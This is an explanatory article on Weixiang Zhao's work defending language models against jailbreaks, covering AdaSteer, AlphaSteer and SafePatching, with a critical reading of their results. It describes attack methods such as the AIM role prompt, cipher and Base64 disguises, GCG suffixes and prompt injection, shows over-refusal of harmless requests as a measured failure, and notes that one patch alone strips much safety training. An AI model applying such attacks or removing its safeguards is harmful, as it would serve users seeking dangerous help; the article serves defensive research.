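# Weixiang Zhao's defenses against LLM jailbreaks: activation steering, safety patching and safer fine-tuning

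## Weixiang Zhao and the problem his work addresses

Weixiang Zhao (赵伟翔) is a computer scientist who works on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He studies post-training, in which developers take a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and train it further to follow instructions, decline dangerous requests or learn a special skill. Training a model to refuse more dangerous requests often makes it refuse harmless ones too, and training it to play a character or reason at length can make it refuse dangerous requests less often. In four papers written between 2024 and 2026, Zhao and his colleagues measure these side effects and try to reduce them.

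According to his web page, Zhao is a doctoral student at the Research Center for Social Computing and Information Retrieval (SCIR), a laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology in northeastern China. He joined it in September 2021, after a bachelor's degree at Northeastern University. He expects to finish his doctorate in July 2026 and lists no position after it. His advisers, Yanyan Zhao and Bing Qin, are co-authors of all four papers. In October 2024 he also became a visiting student at the National University of Singapore under Tat-Seng Chua, with Yang Deng and An Zhang as mentors. Chua, Deng and Zhang are all co-authors of two of the four papers.

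Zhao came to safety from research on emotion in dialogue. Until 2023 he wrote mostly about how a program can recognize what the speakers in a conversation feel and how it can reply with some empathy.

### Adding one ability without losing the others

A language model keeps all its skills in the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training it on something new changes weights that older skills depend on, and those skills may deteriorate. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Zhao's papers repeatedly address the problem of how to add an ability, whatever it is, without weakening others.

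He first met it in continual learning, where a model has to learn tasks one after another. The usual approach gives each task a small block of extra parameters and adds a selection module, which picks the right block for each new input. In *SAPT*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) objected that most existing designs either prevented forgetting or let one task benefit from what the model had learned in another, but not both. Their design links learning and selection through a shared attention mechanism, which weighs how relevant each block is to the input. They reported better results than earlier methods on two benchmarks, with models from 770 million to 13 billion parameters.

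*Both Matter*, a companion paper on emotional intelligence, addresses the same concern. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) observed that fine-tuning a model to classify emotions damaged its general intelligence, so they put the new skill into added modules and regulated how those modules interact with the rest of the model.

Working across languages poses another difficulty, because most safety training methods work in one language at a time and English gets the most attention. *MPO*, a 2025 paper by Zhao, Hu and colleagues, uses a model's behavior in English as the standard for its behavior in other languages. The method trains the model until its reward gap in the target language, roughly the margin by which it favors a good answer over a bad one, is close to the gap in English. They reported safer answers across languages with no loss in general multilingual ability. Zhao also lists *Lens*,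 a paper on improving a model's command of other languages, and *The Gains Do not Make Up for the Losses*, an evaluation of safety training by "unlearning", in which a model is trained to forget harmful material.

### Safety alignment, jailbreaks and over-refusal

Safety alignment trains a model to refuse harmful requests while staying helpful with everything else. It works well on undisguised requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) write this as s′ = A(s₀), where an attack method A turns a plain harmful prompt s₀ into an adversarial prompt s′. The attacker wants a reply that serves the harmful purpose of s₀.

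Some attackers write jailbreak prompts by hand. One well-known example, AIM (short for "Always Intelligent and Machiavellian"), instructs the model to pursue its goals without regard for morality. Others put the request into a form that safety training rarely covered, such as a cipher, Base64 code or a language with little text online. Still others use algorithms such as GCG, which searches for a string of odd-looking tokens to append to the request so that the model is likely to comply.

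Jailbreaks can greatly reduce how often a model refuses harmful requests. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-2-9B-it, a safety-trained model from Google, before modifying it. The model refused 99.42% of the undisguised requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Its average refusal rate fell to 30.40% against five jailbreak methods.

Aligned models also make the opposite mistake of refusing harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal or, in the papers, over-safety. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, give the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process. The user wants to stop a running program, but a model that reacts to the word "kill" may decline to help. Researchers measure over-refusal with sets of harmless prompts that look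 dangerous. XSTest has 250 of them, including a question about building a weapon in the video game Minecraft, and OKTest has 300.

XSTest and OKTest use harmless prompts that look harmful to test whether a model refuses them by mistake. Utility benchmarks also use harmless prompts, but they test whether the model can still do ordinary work, such as answering factual questions, solving arithmetic problems or keeping up a conversation over several turns. Zhao and colleagues report the two separately because a model could answer every XSTest and OKTest prompt and still have become worse at arithmetic.

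A model has to infer a user's intention from the text of the prompt alone, and harmful and harmless prompts can have similar wording. A defense that makes the model more likely to refuse anything that looks suspicious will therefore block more attacks, but it will also make the model less helpful by rejecting more innocent questions. Zhao and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues, who traced over-refusal to models focusing too much on sensitive words and too little on what the user means.

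Their tests of other researchers' defenses on Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-Chat show how much these defenses can reduce a model's usefulness. The unmodified model gave a harmful answer to 24% of jailbreak prompts and refused 8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. SafeDecoding, which raises the probability of words typical of a safety disclaimer, cut harmful answers to 2% but raised refusals of the harmless prompts to 80.8%. ROSE, which suppresses the kind of output that a deliberately bad instruction would produce, cut harmful answers to 1% but raised those refusals to 43.2%. It also lowered the model's conversation score on MT-Bench, a ten-point scale, from 6.01 to 4.14.

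The same group found a more extreme case when it trained the model on three kinds of harmful data in succession. An unlearning method called NPO cut the rate of harmful answers, averaged over the three rounds, from 24.76% to zero, but the model then refused 99.47% of the prompts on XSTest. Its safety score was perfect, yet it was close to useless. Any claim that a defense works therefore needs to include figures for over-refusal and utility.

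The trade-off also appears in Zhao's work on newer systems such as agents, which are models that carry out tasks step by step. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that also learn from a record of their earlier tasks. Experience from entirely harmless tasks made the agents less safe in risky situations, because it reinforced acting over refusing. When the record also contained refusals, the agents regained some safety but began to over-refuse.

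### The four papers

SafePatching came first, in May 2024. The method edits a model's weights after safety training. Zhao is the paper's sole first author and lists it as a preprint.

*Beware of Your Po!* followed in February 2025 and appeared that year at ACL, the main annual conference in computational linguistics. It introduces SaRFT, a way of training a model to play a character while still refusing harmful requests. The title refers to Po, the hero of the film *Kung Fu Panda*. Zhao and Yulin Hu are joint first authors.

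*Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* followed a month later and examines what models lose when they learn to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) published the final version in the proceedings of AAAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence. Zhao, Xingyu Sui, Jiahe Guo and Yulin Hu are equal first authors.

AdaSteer, from April 2025, adjusts the model's internal activations while the model is running and leaves its weights unchanged. Zhao and Jiahe Guo are joint first authors. The paper appeared at EMNLP, another large conference on language processing, in Suzhou in November 2025.

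Zhao's public views on AI risk and governance are brief statements in his papers, which have up to eleven co-authors. In the ethics statement of AdaSteer, Zhao and colleagues write that "no security measure is absolute" and ask for transparent deployment. Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful in SafePatching, where they expect safer models to earn public trust and so spread into customer service and education. They also think an efficient method could help standardize safety work and make it easier to comply with regulation. They concede that malicious users may still exploit such models for fraud or disinformation, and they want SafePatching used only for research. Neither statement covers what the rules for AI should be.

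### Two ways of scoring safety

The papers do not all measure safety in the same way, and their figures are easy to misread as a result.

SafePatching measures the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak prompts that draw a harmful answer. Zhao and colleagues judge the answers with a classifier, a smaller language model that other researchers had trained on human labels. It sorts each answer into one of six categories. Five count as harmless: the model declines, disputes the question's premise, gives both sides of an issue, adds a disclaimer or referral to an expert, or responds that it does not know. An attack counts as successful only in the sixth, when the model does what the prompt asked. In a small check of 50 sampled cases, the classifier and OpenAI's GPT-4o both agreed well with human judgments, matching them 96.7% and 97.8% of the time.

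AdaSteer and SaRFT use a refusal rate, the share of prompts that the model declines. For AdaSteer, Zhao and colleagues show GPT-4o each question and answer and ask whether the answer explicitly rejects the question. They call the share of answers that do the "defense success rate", which overstates what they measure, because they don't check whether the other answers are harmful. For SaRFT, they also use GPT-4o to count refusals, but call the result the refusal rate.

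For a clear refusal or a set of working instructions, the two measures agree. They part over what lies between.

| Reply to a harmful prompt | Refusal rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines | Defense succeeds | Defense succeeds |
| A harmless general discussion, with no refusal | Defense fails | Defense succeeds |
| Garbled text | Defense fails | Defense probably succeeds |
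| Instructions for doing the harm | Defense fails | Defense fails |

The "probably" is there because the classifier has no category for nonsense, though nonsense hardly amounts to doing what the prompt asked. An attack success rate can make a defense look effective when it has actually broken the model, since a model that produces only blank space gives no harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues had to strictly limit one part of their training to avoid such output. A refusal rate can make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the AdaSteer experiments, none of the three original models refused any of the prompts written in cipher, but their replies were not necessarily all harmful. Models of this size, seven to nine billion parameters, may well fail to decode a cipher and answer with gibberish, which the refusal rate would count as a failed defense.

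Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% therefore doesn't give the share of harmful replies. If the judge recognized refusals correctly, a refusal rate of 90% means that at most 10% of replies were harmful, and the true share may be much lower.

Zhao and colleagues also score over-refusal differently for AdaSteer and SafePatching, even on the same XSTest prompts. For AdaSteer, they report the share of replies that fully comply, so a reply that first declines and then answers counts against the model. For SafePatching, a human annotator counted only full refusals, so such a reply does not count against the model.

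## Steering activations to refuse jailbreaks: AdaSteer

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token, or piece of text, as a long vector of numbers. These vectors are the model's activations. Activation steering adds another vector to them while the model runs. In its simplest form,

h′ = h + λv

where h is an activation, v is a vector that points toward the behavior the developer wants, and λ sets how hard to push. To get a v for refusal, researchers usually record activations for prompts that the model refuses and for prompts that it answers, average each group and subtract one average from the other. Adding v then makes the model more likely to refuse.

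In this simple form, the steering strength λ is the same for every prompt. Zhao and colleagues argue that a fixed strength that stops one kind of jailbreak can be too weak for another, and that it also makes the model refuse some harmless prompts. AdaSteer instead computes the strength for each prompt.

### How AdaSteer works

The method starts from three groups of prompts: harmful requests that the model refuses, harmful requests that it answers, and harmless requests that it answers. The harmful requests contain no jailbreaks and come from AdvBench and three similar collections. The harmless ones come from OR-Bench, a set of safe prompts that models tend to refuse. A safety-trained model answers few harmful requests without a jailbreak, so Zhao and colleagues used only 15 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 13 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 5 for Google's Gemma-2-9B, and made each model's other two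 groups the same size. They were surprised that so few prompts were enough.

They average the activations of each group at the last token of the prompt and take two differences:

r = (refused harmful) − (answered harmful)

d = (answered harmless) − (answered harmful)

They call r the rejection direction and d the harmfulness direction, although d points toward harmless prompts. Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue that averages like these ignore the variety among prompts and leave a lot of noise in the steering vector. Their defense for models that also read images, *SafeSteer*, keeps only the main directions of variation instead.

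When a new prompt arrives, AdaSteer measures where it lies along each direction. With m as the average activation of the answered harmful prompts, the two positions are

p₁ = (h − m)·r and p₂ = (h − m)·d

A low p₁ means the prompt lies far from the ones the model refuses, and a high p₂ means it resembles harmless prompts. AdaSteer measures each position at a single layer, and the developers choose the one where the groups separate best. In Llama-3.1, they use layer 8 for p₁ and layer 13 for p₂.

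Two straight lines turn the positions into strengths:

λ₁ = w₁p₁ + b₁ and λ₂ = w₂p₂ + b₂

To fit the refusal line, Zhao and his co-authors steered harmful prompts that the model had answered and recorded how much push it took to get a refusal. For the compliance line they took harmless prompts that the refusal push had wrongly blocked and recorded how much opposite push it took to get an answer. They then adjusted both lines on a validation set, which contained more OR-Bench prompts and four popular handwritten jailbreaks. Finally they capped the strengths at both ends, because an extreme value can make the model's output fall apart. The model runs with

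h′ = h + λ₁r + λ₂c

at every layer and every token, where c is a "compliance vector" derived from d.

Zhao and colleagues call the fitting procedure logistic regression, but logistic regression gives an S-shaped curve and their formulas are linear. They call the patterns behind the two lines the Rejection Law and the Harmfulness Law. Under the Rejection Law, prompts farther from refusal along r need a stronger push. This is expected from the geometry, because each unit of λ₁ moves the activation a fixed distance along r. If the model starts to refuse past a certain point, the push it needs grows with the distance from that point. Under the Harmfulness Law, prompts farther toward the harmless end of d need a stronger push toward compliance.

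The averages for Llama-3.1 show the lines at work. AutoDAN is one of the automated attacks, and AlpacaEval is a set of ordinary instructions.

| Average for Llama-3.1 | AutoDAN | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Position along r (p₁) | −74.84 | −50.96 |
| Refusal strength (λ₁) | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Position along d (p₂) | −17.36 | 5.98 |
| Compliance strength (λ₂) | 0.03 | 0.22 |

Llama's refusal line is λ₁ = −0.02p₁ − 1.2, with limits of 0.08 and 0.22. For the AutoDAN average this gives 0.30, which the upper limit cuts to 0.22. For AlpacaEval it gives −0.18, which the lower limit raises to 0.08. The reported average λ₁ for AlpacaEval is 0.09, presumably because a few prompts lie above the lower limit. By these rounded figures, λ₁ varies only when p₁ is between about −71 and −64 and is constant on either side, so on Llama the line works much like a switch between a weak push and a strong one.

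Some of the other printed values fall outside the listed limits. The refusal strength for AIM appears as −0.21, below the lower limit, and is probably 0.21 with a stray minus sign. The compliance strengths for XSTest and OKTest average 0.32 and 0.30, above the listed maximum of 0.25.

### One direction or two

Zhao and colleagues describe AdaSteer as steering along two directions. Their formula for the compliance vector, equation 9 in the paper, is

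c = r rᵀd

The product rᵀd is a single number. If we call it k, then c = kr, and the whole intervention at a given layer becomes

h′ = h + (λ₁ + kλ₂)r

As printed, AdaSteer's formula only pushes an activation toward or away from refusal. The harmfulness direction d helps set the strength of the push, and k can differ between layers, but the push never points along d. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of steering defenses, reimplements AdaSteer with the same formula and describes it as a projection of the harmfulness direction onto the rejection direction.

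The second measurement can still change whether AdaSteer pushes a prompt toward refusal or away from it. If k were −1, the AutoDAN prompts in the table would get a net push of 0.22 − 0.03 = 0.19 toward refusal. The AlpacaEval prompts would get 0.09 − 0.22 = −0.13, a push away from it. Without λ₂, AdaSteer would push both groups toward refusal.

### Results on seven attacks

Zhao and colleagues tested the three models against seven attacks: AIM, AutoDAN, Cipher, GCG, Jailbroken, Multilingual and ReNeLLM. They measured how often the models refused the attacks, how often they fully answered harmless prompts from XSTest and OKTest, and their win rate on AlpacaEval. The win rate compares the defended model's answers with the original model's, so 50% means no change in quality.

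| Model | Attacks refused, % | Harmless prompts answered, % | AlpacaEval win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.57 → 91.86 | 94.40 → 97.85 | 50.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.43 → 91.71 | 95.00 → 91.10 | 48.36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.29 → 85.86 | 86.25 → 92.80 | 48.28 |

The preprint gives 38.14% as the undefended average for Llama, but the seven scores beside it average 44.57%. The printed average would be correct if the Multilingual score were 22 rather than 67, so either the average or that score is probably left over from an earlier draft. The improvement is large with either average.

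None of the six other defenses came close to AdaSteer on all three models. Two of them, ROSE and Self-CD, work at decoding time by contrasting the model's predictions under different instructions to change the probability of each next word. ROSE was the strongest of the six on Llama, where it refused 79.86% of attacks, but its AlpacaEval win rate was 2.80%, and Self-CD's was no better. Such a low win rate is a serious drawback, though it doesn't have to mean the answers are useless, since a model that is slightly worse every time loses every comparison. The other four defenses steer activations. Jailbreak Antidote was the best of the six on Qwen, with 69.57% of attacks refused. Surgical, which is meant to remove the part of the refusal vector that causes false refusals, was the best on Gemma with 79.00%, though its win rate there fell to 39.00%.

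AdaSteer also has drawbacks. With it, Qwen answered fewer harmless prompts, though two appendix tables differ on whether the larger drop was on XSTest or OKTest. Gemma's refusal rate on GCG fell from 90% to 86%, while all six competing methods kept it at 90% or higher. On a smaller Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, AdaSteer raised the average refusal rate from 23.86% to 80.29%. But that model still refused only 48% of ReNeLLM prompts, and its win rate dropped to 45.72%.

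Zhao and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the refusal push, the models refused only 40 to 57% of attacks. Without the compliance push, they refused about as many attacks as with the full method, or more, but they handled harmless prompts worse. Llama answered only 74.35% of them, and the win rate fell to 36.37% on Qwen and 33.08% on Gemma.

In another test, they replaced c with −r, the reversed rejection direction. They took the lower win rates, between 46.00% and 48.05%, as evidence that AdaSteer needs both directions. But if c already lies along r, the swap only changes how strongly each layer contributes. Qwen's refusal rate on attacks fell from 91.71% to 87.43%, while Gemma's rose from 85.86% to 91.43%, and Gemma also answered more harmless prompts. These mixed results look more like a change of scale than the loss of a second direction.

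Qwen is also where the Harmfulness Law fails. Zhao and his co-authors concede in the appendix that the harmfulness direction doesn't clearly separate prompts on this model, and they credit its good results to further tuning on the validation set. In their figures, the attacks even tend to lie farther toward the supposedly harmless end than the harmless prompts do, with averages between 39.86 and 54.87 along d, compared with 36.76 to 42.58 for the harmless sets. The fitted line slopes the opposite way from the one on Llama and Gemma.

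As a result, Multilingual attacks and harmless OKTest prompts get almost the same steering on Qwen. Their average refusal strengths are 0.17 and 0.16, and their compliance strengths are 0.09 and 0.12. The defended model still refuses 90% of the Multilingual attacks and answers most of the OKTest prompts. The averages may hide differences between individual prompts, but much of the gap in refusals probably comes from Qwen's own safety training, so that similar steering triggers refusal more readily for a harmful request than for a harmless one.

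### Attacks the defense has not seen

AdaSteer adapts its steering strengths to each prompt. Zhao and colleagues also describe it as "dynamically adapting to emerging attack strategies", which is a much stronger claim. The directions, lines and limits stay fixed once the developers have fitted them, and the paper includes no attacks optimized against the steered model.

The seven attacks test whether a defense built mostly from plain harmful requests also works on disguised ones, and it does so impressively. But the attacks were not all equally new, since AIM came from the same list of popular jailbreaks as the four validation prompts. The authors kept their validation jailbreaks out of the final test, but they used AdvBench for both the rejection direction and the requests inside the attacks.

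*Steering Beyond the Support*, a later paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, addresses this weakness. It argues that existing steering defenses depend on a fixed set of training examples and fail on unfamiliar attacks. Its method simulates jailbroken activations inside the model, without examples of any jailbreak, and trains the steering on those. This kept attack success rates mostly below 5% across three models and six families of attack.

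An attacker may also know about the defense and work around it. *CounterSteer* (2026) tests a steering defense against attackers who adapt to it. The defense targets indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. On the paper's two main models, it cut an adaptive attacker's success rate to about a quarter of the undefended rate. It remained somewhat vulnerable to attacks that altered the details of an agent's action instead of replacing the action. AdaSteer has no comparable result in its favor. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2026) uses access to a model's activations to attack it, and raised the average harmfulness score of models specially hardened against jailbreaks from 6% to 70%. But an attacker with that much access could simply run the model without AdaSteer. It is harder to say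 what an attacker could do to a public chatbot with prompts alone.

The compliance push is one possible weakness. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering a model to refuse fewer harmless prompts also made it easier to jailbreak, even though the attackers couldn't see or change the steering. The paper didn't test AdaSteer, which tries to give the compliance push only to harmless prompts. But on Qwen, AIM attacks received an average compliance strength of 0.31, slightly more than any of the harmless test sets. The refusal push still stopped every AIM prompt in the test, but a disguise that also lowered the refusal push might get through.

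### AlphaSteer and an independent comparison

Two months after AdaSteer, Zhao co-wrote a different solution to the same problem. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with one that a learned matrix Δ computes from the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh

The goal is for Δh, the change steering makes to the activations, to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r for harmful ones.

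To get the first property, Sheng and her co-authors collect activations from many harmless prompts and find the directions in which these have almost no component. These directions approximate a null space. A projection matrix P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in them, so it removes nearly everything from a typical harmless activation. They then use regression to find a second matrix that turns what remains of a harmful activation into r, with a penalty that keeps the matrix from growing too large. Multiplying the two matrices gives Δ. AlphaSteer therefore needs no threshold or fitted line to decide which prompts to steer, but developers must still choose λ, the layers and the cutoff for "almost no component".

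In Sheng and colleagues' tests on the same three models, AlphaSteer raised average refusal rates on seven attacks to about 92% for Llama, 97% for Qwen and 98% for Gemma. Adding r to every prompt raised them to between 99% and 100%, but it also shifts harmless prompts by the same amount. They report that AlphaSteer largely preserved the models' usefulness, including their ability to solve math problems.

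These refusal rates can't be compared with AdaSteer's. Six of the seven attacks have the same names in both papers, but the undefended models' refusal rates are very different. Undefended Qwen refused 92% of AIM prompts and 88% of GCG prompts in the AdaSteer experiments, but only 25% and 22% in the AlphaSteer ones. The attack prompts or the test setup must have differed substantially.

An independent comparison in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) covers AlphaSteer, CAST and fixed steering on seven models, but not AdaSteer. Another, by Canesse and colleagues, tests AdaSteer and AlphaSteer side by side. For each model, they collected 50 harmful prompts that it had answered and generated variants of each prompt. Nineteen variants keep the harmful intent but change the wording, spelling or language. Ten are harmless, of which five copy the structure of the original request and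 five reuse its dangerous words.

The averages below cover four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. AST steers with a fixed strength, and CAST adds the same vector only when a prompt matches a learned condition.

| Defense | Harmful prompts refused, % | Harmless variants not refused, % | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 98.4 | – |
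| AST | 90.2 | 51.5 | −16.5 |
| CAST | 72.5 | 80.3 | −1.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8 | 89.7 | −7.0 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3 | 83.1 | −6.0 |

The comparison supports the main idea behind AdaSteer, which refused nearly as many harmful prompts as fixed steering and far fewer harmless ones. But the side effects are much larger than in Zhao's own tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, one of two models that both groups used, AdaSteer cut the share of harmless variants that the model didn't refuse from 97.1% to 65.3%. Zhao and his co-authors had found a small improvement for the same model on XSTest and OKTest. On Mistral-7B, that share barely fell, but the MMLU score dropped by 11.85 points, a kind of loss that AlpacaEval may not reveal.

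AlphaSteer also had trouble with Llama. With it, the model did not refuse 73.8% of the harmless variants, and most of the prompts it wrongly refused shared the structure of a harmful request. AlphaSteer's null-space constraint protects prompts that resemble the harmless examples used to build it, and a harmless question phrased like a dangerous one may not resemble them closely enough.

Differences in implementation may explain part of the gap between the two sets of AdaSteer results. Canesse and colleagues refitted the method on their own prompts. They applied the refusal push only from the middle layers onward and the compliance push only in the last quarter, whereas Zhao's group steered every layer. Their harmless variants are also harder than most, since each closely imitates a request that had already fooled the model. The two harmful prompts they print as examples are direct questions,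 so their results are better evidence about plain harmful requests than about elaborate disguises such as ciphers.

They also tested AdaSteer and AlphaSteer on Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters. Zhao's group had tested nothing above 14 billion and left open whether AdaSteer would work on models of 30 billion or more. On Llama-4-Scout, AdaSteer raised refusals of harmful prompts from 18.0% to 73.6%, but the share of harmless variants that the model didn't refuse fell from 98.6% to 84.2%. AlphaSteer refused more harmful prompts (79.7%) but left fewer harmless variants unrefused (74.8%), the reverse of how the two methods compared on the smaller models.

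## Patching weights after safety training: SafePatching

SafePatching repairs chat models that have already had safety training but still answer some jailbreak prompts and refuse too many harmless ones. Unlike AdaSteer, which adjusts activations for every prompt, SafePatching changes the weights once, after which the model runs at its normal speed. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) aimed to fix both faults without reducing utility, using only harmful training data. They tested the method on released models, not on models that had lost their safety through later fine-tuning, a problem for which other researchers have built separate methods.

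### Making two patches

SafePatching builds on task arithmetic, an idea from research on merging models. Developers fine-tune a model on a task, then subtract the original weights from the new ones to get a difference that roughly captures what the model learned. Adding this difference to a related model tends to strengthen its skill at the task, and subtracting it tends to weaken that skill. Developers can also add several differences to one model, though these may conflict where they change the same weights.

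SafePatching makes two such differences from the same data, which pairs harmful questions x with harmful answers y. Models normally learn to imitate an answer by reducing the loss

L = −log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer. Gradient descent reduces L and makes the harmful answers more likely. Gradient ascent increases L and makes them less likely, which is a common way to make a model "unlearn" something. Zhao and colleagues train one copy of the original model θ in each direction and subtract the original weights:

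S = θ_ascent − θ (the safety patch)

O = θ_descent − θ (the over-refusal patch)

SafePatching repairs a model with a patch from a copy trained to be harmful. A model without safety training hardly refuses anything, so Zhao and colleagues expected that changing the weights toward such a model would reduce refusals of harmless questions too.

Gradient ascent has to stop early because the loss has no upper limit, and the model can keep moving away from the harmful answers until it produces only blank space. The experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat used 62 steps of ascent and 141 of descent.

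### Combining the patches

The two patches have opposing effects, which would partly cancel out if both were added in full. SafePatching therefore keeps a random share p of the weight changes in each patch, sets the others to zero and divides what remains by p. This adapts a technique called DARE, short for "drop and rescale". Zhao and colleagues used p = 0.3.

Suppose ten weights each change by 0.06, for a total of 0.6. With p = 0.3, about three of the changes remain. Dividing each by 0.3 gives 0.2, and three of these again total 0.6. For any one weight, the expected change is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.06, the same as before.

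SafePatching doesn't leave every weight to chance, however. It ranks them by their SNIP score, a measure from research on shrinking neural networks:

score = |w × ∂L/∂w|

The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight w became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1, while a larger weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.01 scores only 0.02. Zhao and colleagues average the scores over the harmful data. They take the top 3% of weights for the safety patch, remove any that are also in the top 2% for the over-refusal patch, and always keep the rest of that 3%. They then add randomly chosen weights until each patch reaches 30%. The paper's formula defines a set of always-kept weights only for the safety patch, though a figure suggests the over-refusal patch has one too.

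If S′ and O′ are the thinned patches, the repaired model is

θ_new = θ + (αS′ + βO′) / p

where α and β set the strength of each patch.

Dividing by p preserves the expected change only for weights that SafePatching keeps at random. SafePatching also divides the protected changes by 0.3, which makes them more than three times as large. In the example above, a protected weight would always change by 0.2. The selection step therefore strengthens the changes that matter most for safety and keeps them separate from the other patch.

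### Results on four models

Zhao and colleagues trained the patches on 500 successful jailbreaks from four attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR (in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until it jailbreaks another) and ICA (which puts examples of harmful answers into the prompt). For each attack, they tested 100 "seen" requests and 50 "unseen" ones. The unseen requests are new but use the same four attacks, so the results don't show how the method handles a new kind of jailbreak.

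| Model | Attack success, seen, % | Attack success, unseen, % | XSTest refusals, % | OKTest refusals, % | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24.00 → 7.25 | 21.00 → 7.50 | 8.00 → 3.33 | 4.67 → 2.33 | 6.01 → 6.14 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.50 → 4.75 | 18.50 → 13.50 | 2.80 → 1.60 | 9.67 → 6.33 | 8.20 → 8.18 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 24.50 → 1.75 | 34.00 → 15.00 | 28.80 → 16.00 | 23.33 → 14.67 | 6.82 → 6.94 |
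| Mistral-7B | 75.00 → 6.75 | 69.50 → 15.50 | 14.00 → 5.20 | 6.33 → 3.33 | 6.49 → 6.38 |

On all four models, SafePatching reduced both average attack success and refusals of harmless prompts. Average scores on general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and math changed by less than half a point.

The paper gives Llama-2's XSTest refusal rate after patching as 3.33% in one table and 7.60% in another. If the higher figure is correct, SafePatching removed only one of the original 20 refusals. The OKTest figure is the same in both tables.

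On three of the models, the patches also worked much better on seen requests than on unseen ones. AutoDAN's success rate on Mistral fell from 97% to 23% on seen requests, but only from 92% to 56% on unseen ones. On Gemma, ICA's success rate fell from 29% to zero on seen requests, but only from 46% to 40% on unseen ones. Some of the improvement therefore seems specific to the training requests.

The small MT-Bench gain on Llama-2 may come from fewer unnecessary objections. When a user asked the original model to list the names in a news article, it first objected to the word "Gigafactory" and to the assumption that the chief executives were men. The patched model listed the names without objecting. GPT-4o gave the original response an 8 and the patched model's response a 10.

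Of the other defenses, only SafeDecoding and ROSE blocked more attacks on Llama-2 than SafePatching, and both caused the heavy over-refusal described earlier. Unlearning by gradient ascent, with a penalty for drifting from the original model on general text, blocked fewer attacks than SafePatching, leaving attack success on seen prompts at 12.25%. It also made the model less useful, raising XSTest refusals to 35.20% and cutting the MT-Bench score to 4.01.

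### What each part contributes

Zhao and colleagues also compared SafePatching with simpler ways of using the patches on Llama-2.

| Version | Attack success, seen, % | Attack success, unseen, % | XSTest refusals, % | OKTest refusals, % | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.00 | 21.00 | 8.00 | 4.67 | 6.01 |
| Safety patch alone | 11.25 | 7.00 | 10.67 | 12.80 | 5.88 |
| Over-refusal patch alone | 81.00 | 86.00 | 0 | 0 | 5.76 |
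| Plain task arithmetic | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.33 | 8.40 | 6.08 |
| SafePatching | 7.25 | 7.50 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 6.14 |

Plain task arithmetic, which randomly thins both patches and adds them without SNIP selection, is almost as safe as SafePatching. The selection step mainly reduces over-refusal. If the true XSTest figure is 7.60%, the only evidence for this reduction is from OKTest, where SafePatching refused 7 of 300 harmless prompts and task arithmetic refused about 25.

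When the researchers instead protected the weights that ranked highly for both patches, attack success on seen prompts rose to 10.75% and OKTest refusals rose to 4.80%. This supports their decision to keep the most important changes apart. In Llama-2, the top weights for safety were mostly in the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, and those for over-refusal in the attention parts of the lower layers.

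The over-refusal patch is dangerous by itself. With only this patch applied, Llama-2 refused no harmless prompts but gave harmful answers to 81% of the seen attacks. Anyone who obtained the patch and the original weights could undo much of the model's safety training, so developers would have to guard the patch.

### Choosing the settings

SafePatching used the same retention rate and SNIP cutoffs for all four models. Developers mainly have to tune α and β, which takes no further training because they can re-add the stored patches at different strengths.

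A larger α makes the model safer but increases over-refusal, and a larger β does the opposite. If refusals on XSTest or OKTest rise, developers can try a lower α or a higher β. If attack success rises, they can try the reverse. Meaningless output, which Zhao and colleagues saw especially on Mistral and Gemma, suggests that at least one value is too high. It therefore helps to read some of the answers as well as the safety scores.

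For the two Llama models and Mistral, the researchers set α to 1 and β between 0.1 and 0.2. For Gemma they used α = 0.01 and β = 0.5, which gives the over-refusal patch fifty times the weight of the safety patch. Gemma still became much safer. Perhaps gradient ascent changed its weights so much that a hundredth of the safety patch was enough, but the paper doesn't explain the choice.

They also ran SafePatching through the three-round test in which NPO had made Llama-2 refuse nearly every XSTest prompt. The test simulates a developer patching a model repeatedly as new problems appear, and its rounds covered drugs and weapons, then animal abuse, then misinformation. With SafePatching, averaged over the rounds, the rate of harmful answers fell from 24.76% to 8.38%, XSTest refusals fell from 8% to 4.33%, and the MT-Bench score stayed almost the same at 5.99. Gradient ascent reduced harmful answers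 further, to 3.10%, but raised XSTest refusals to 27.07% and cut the MT-Bench score to 2.65.

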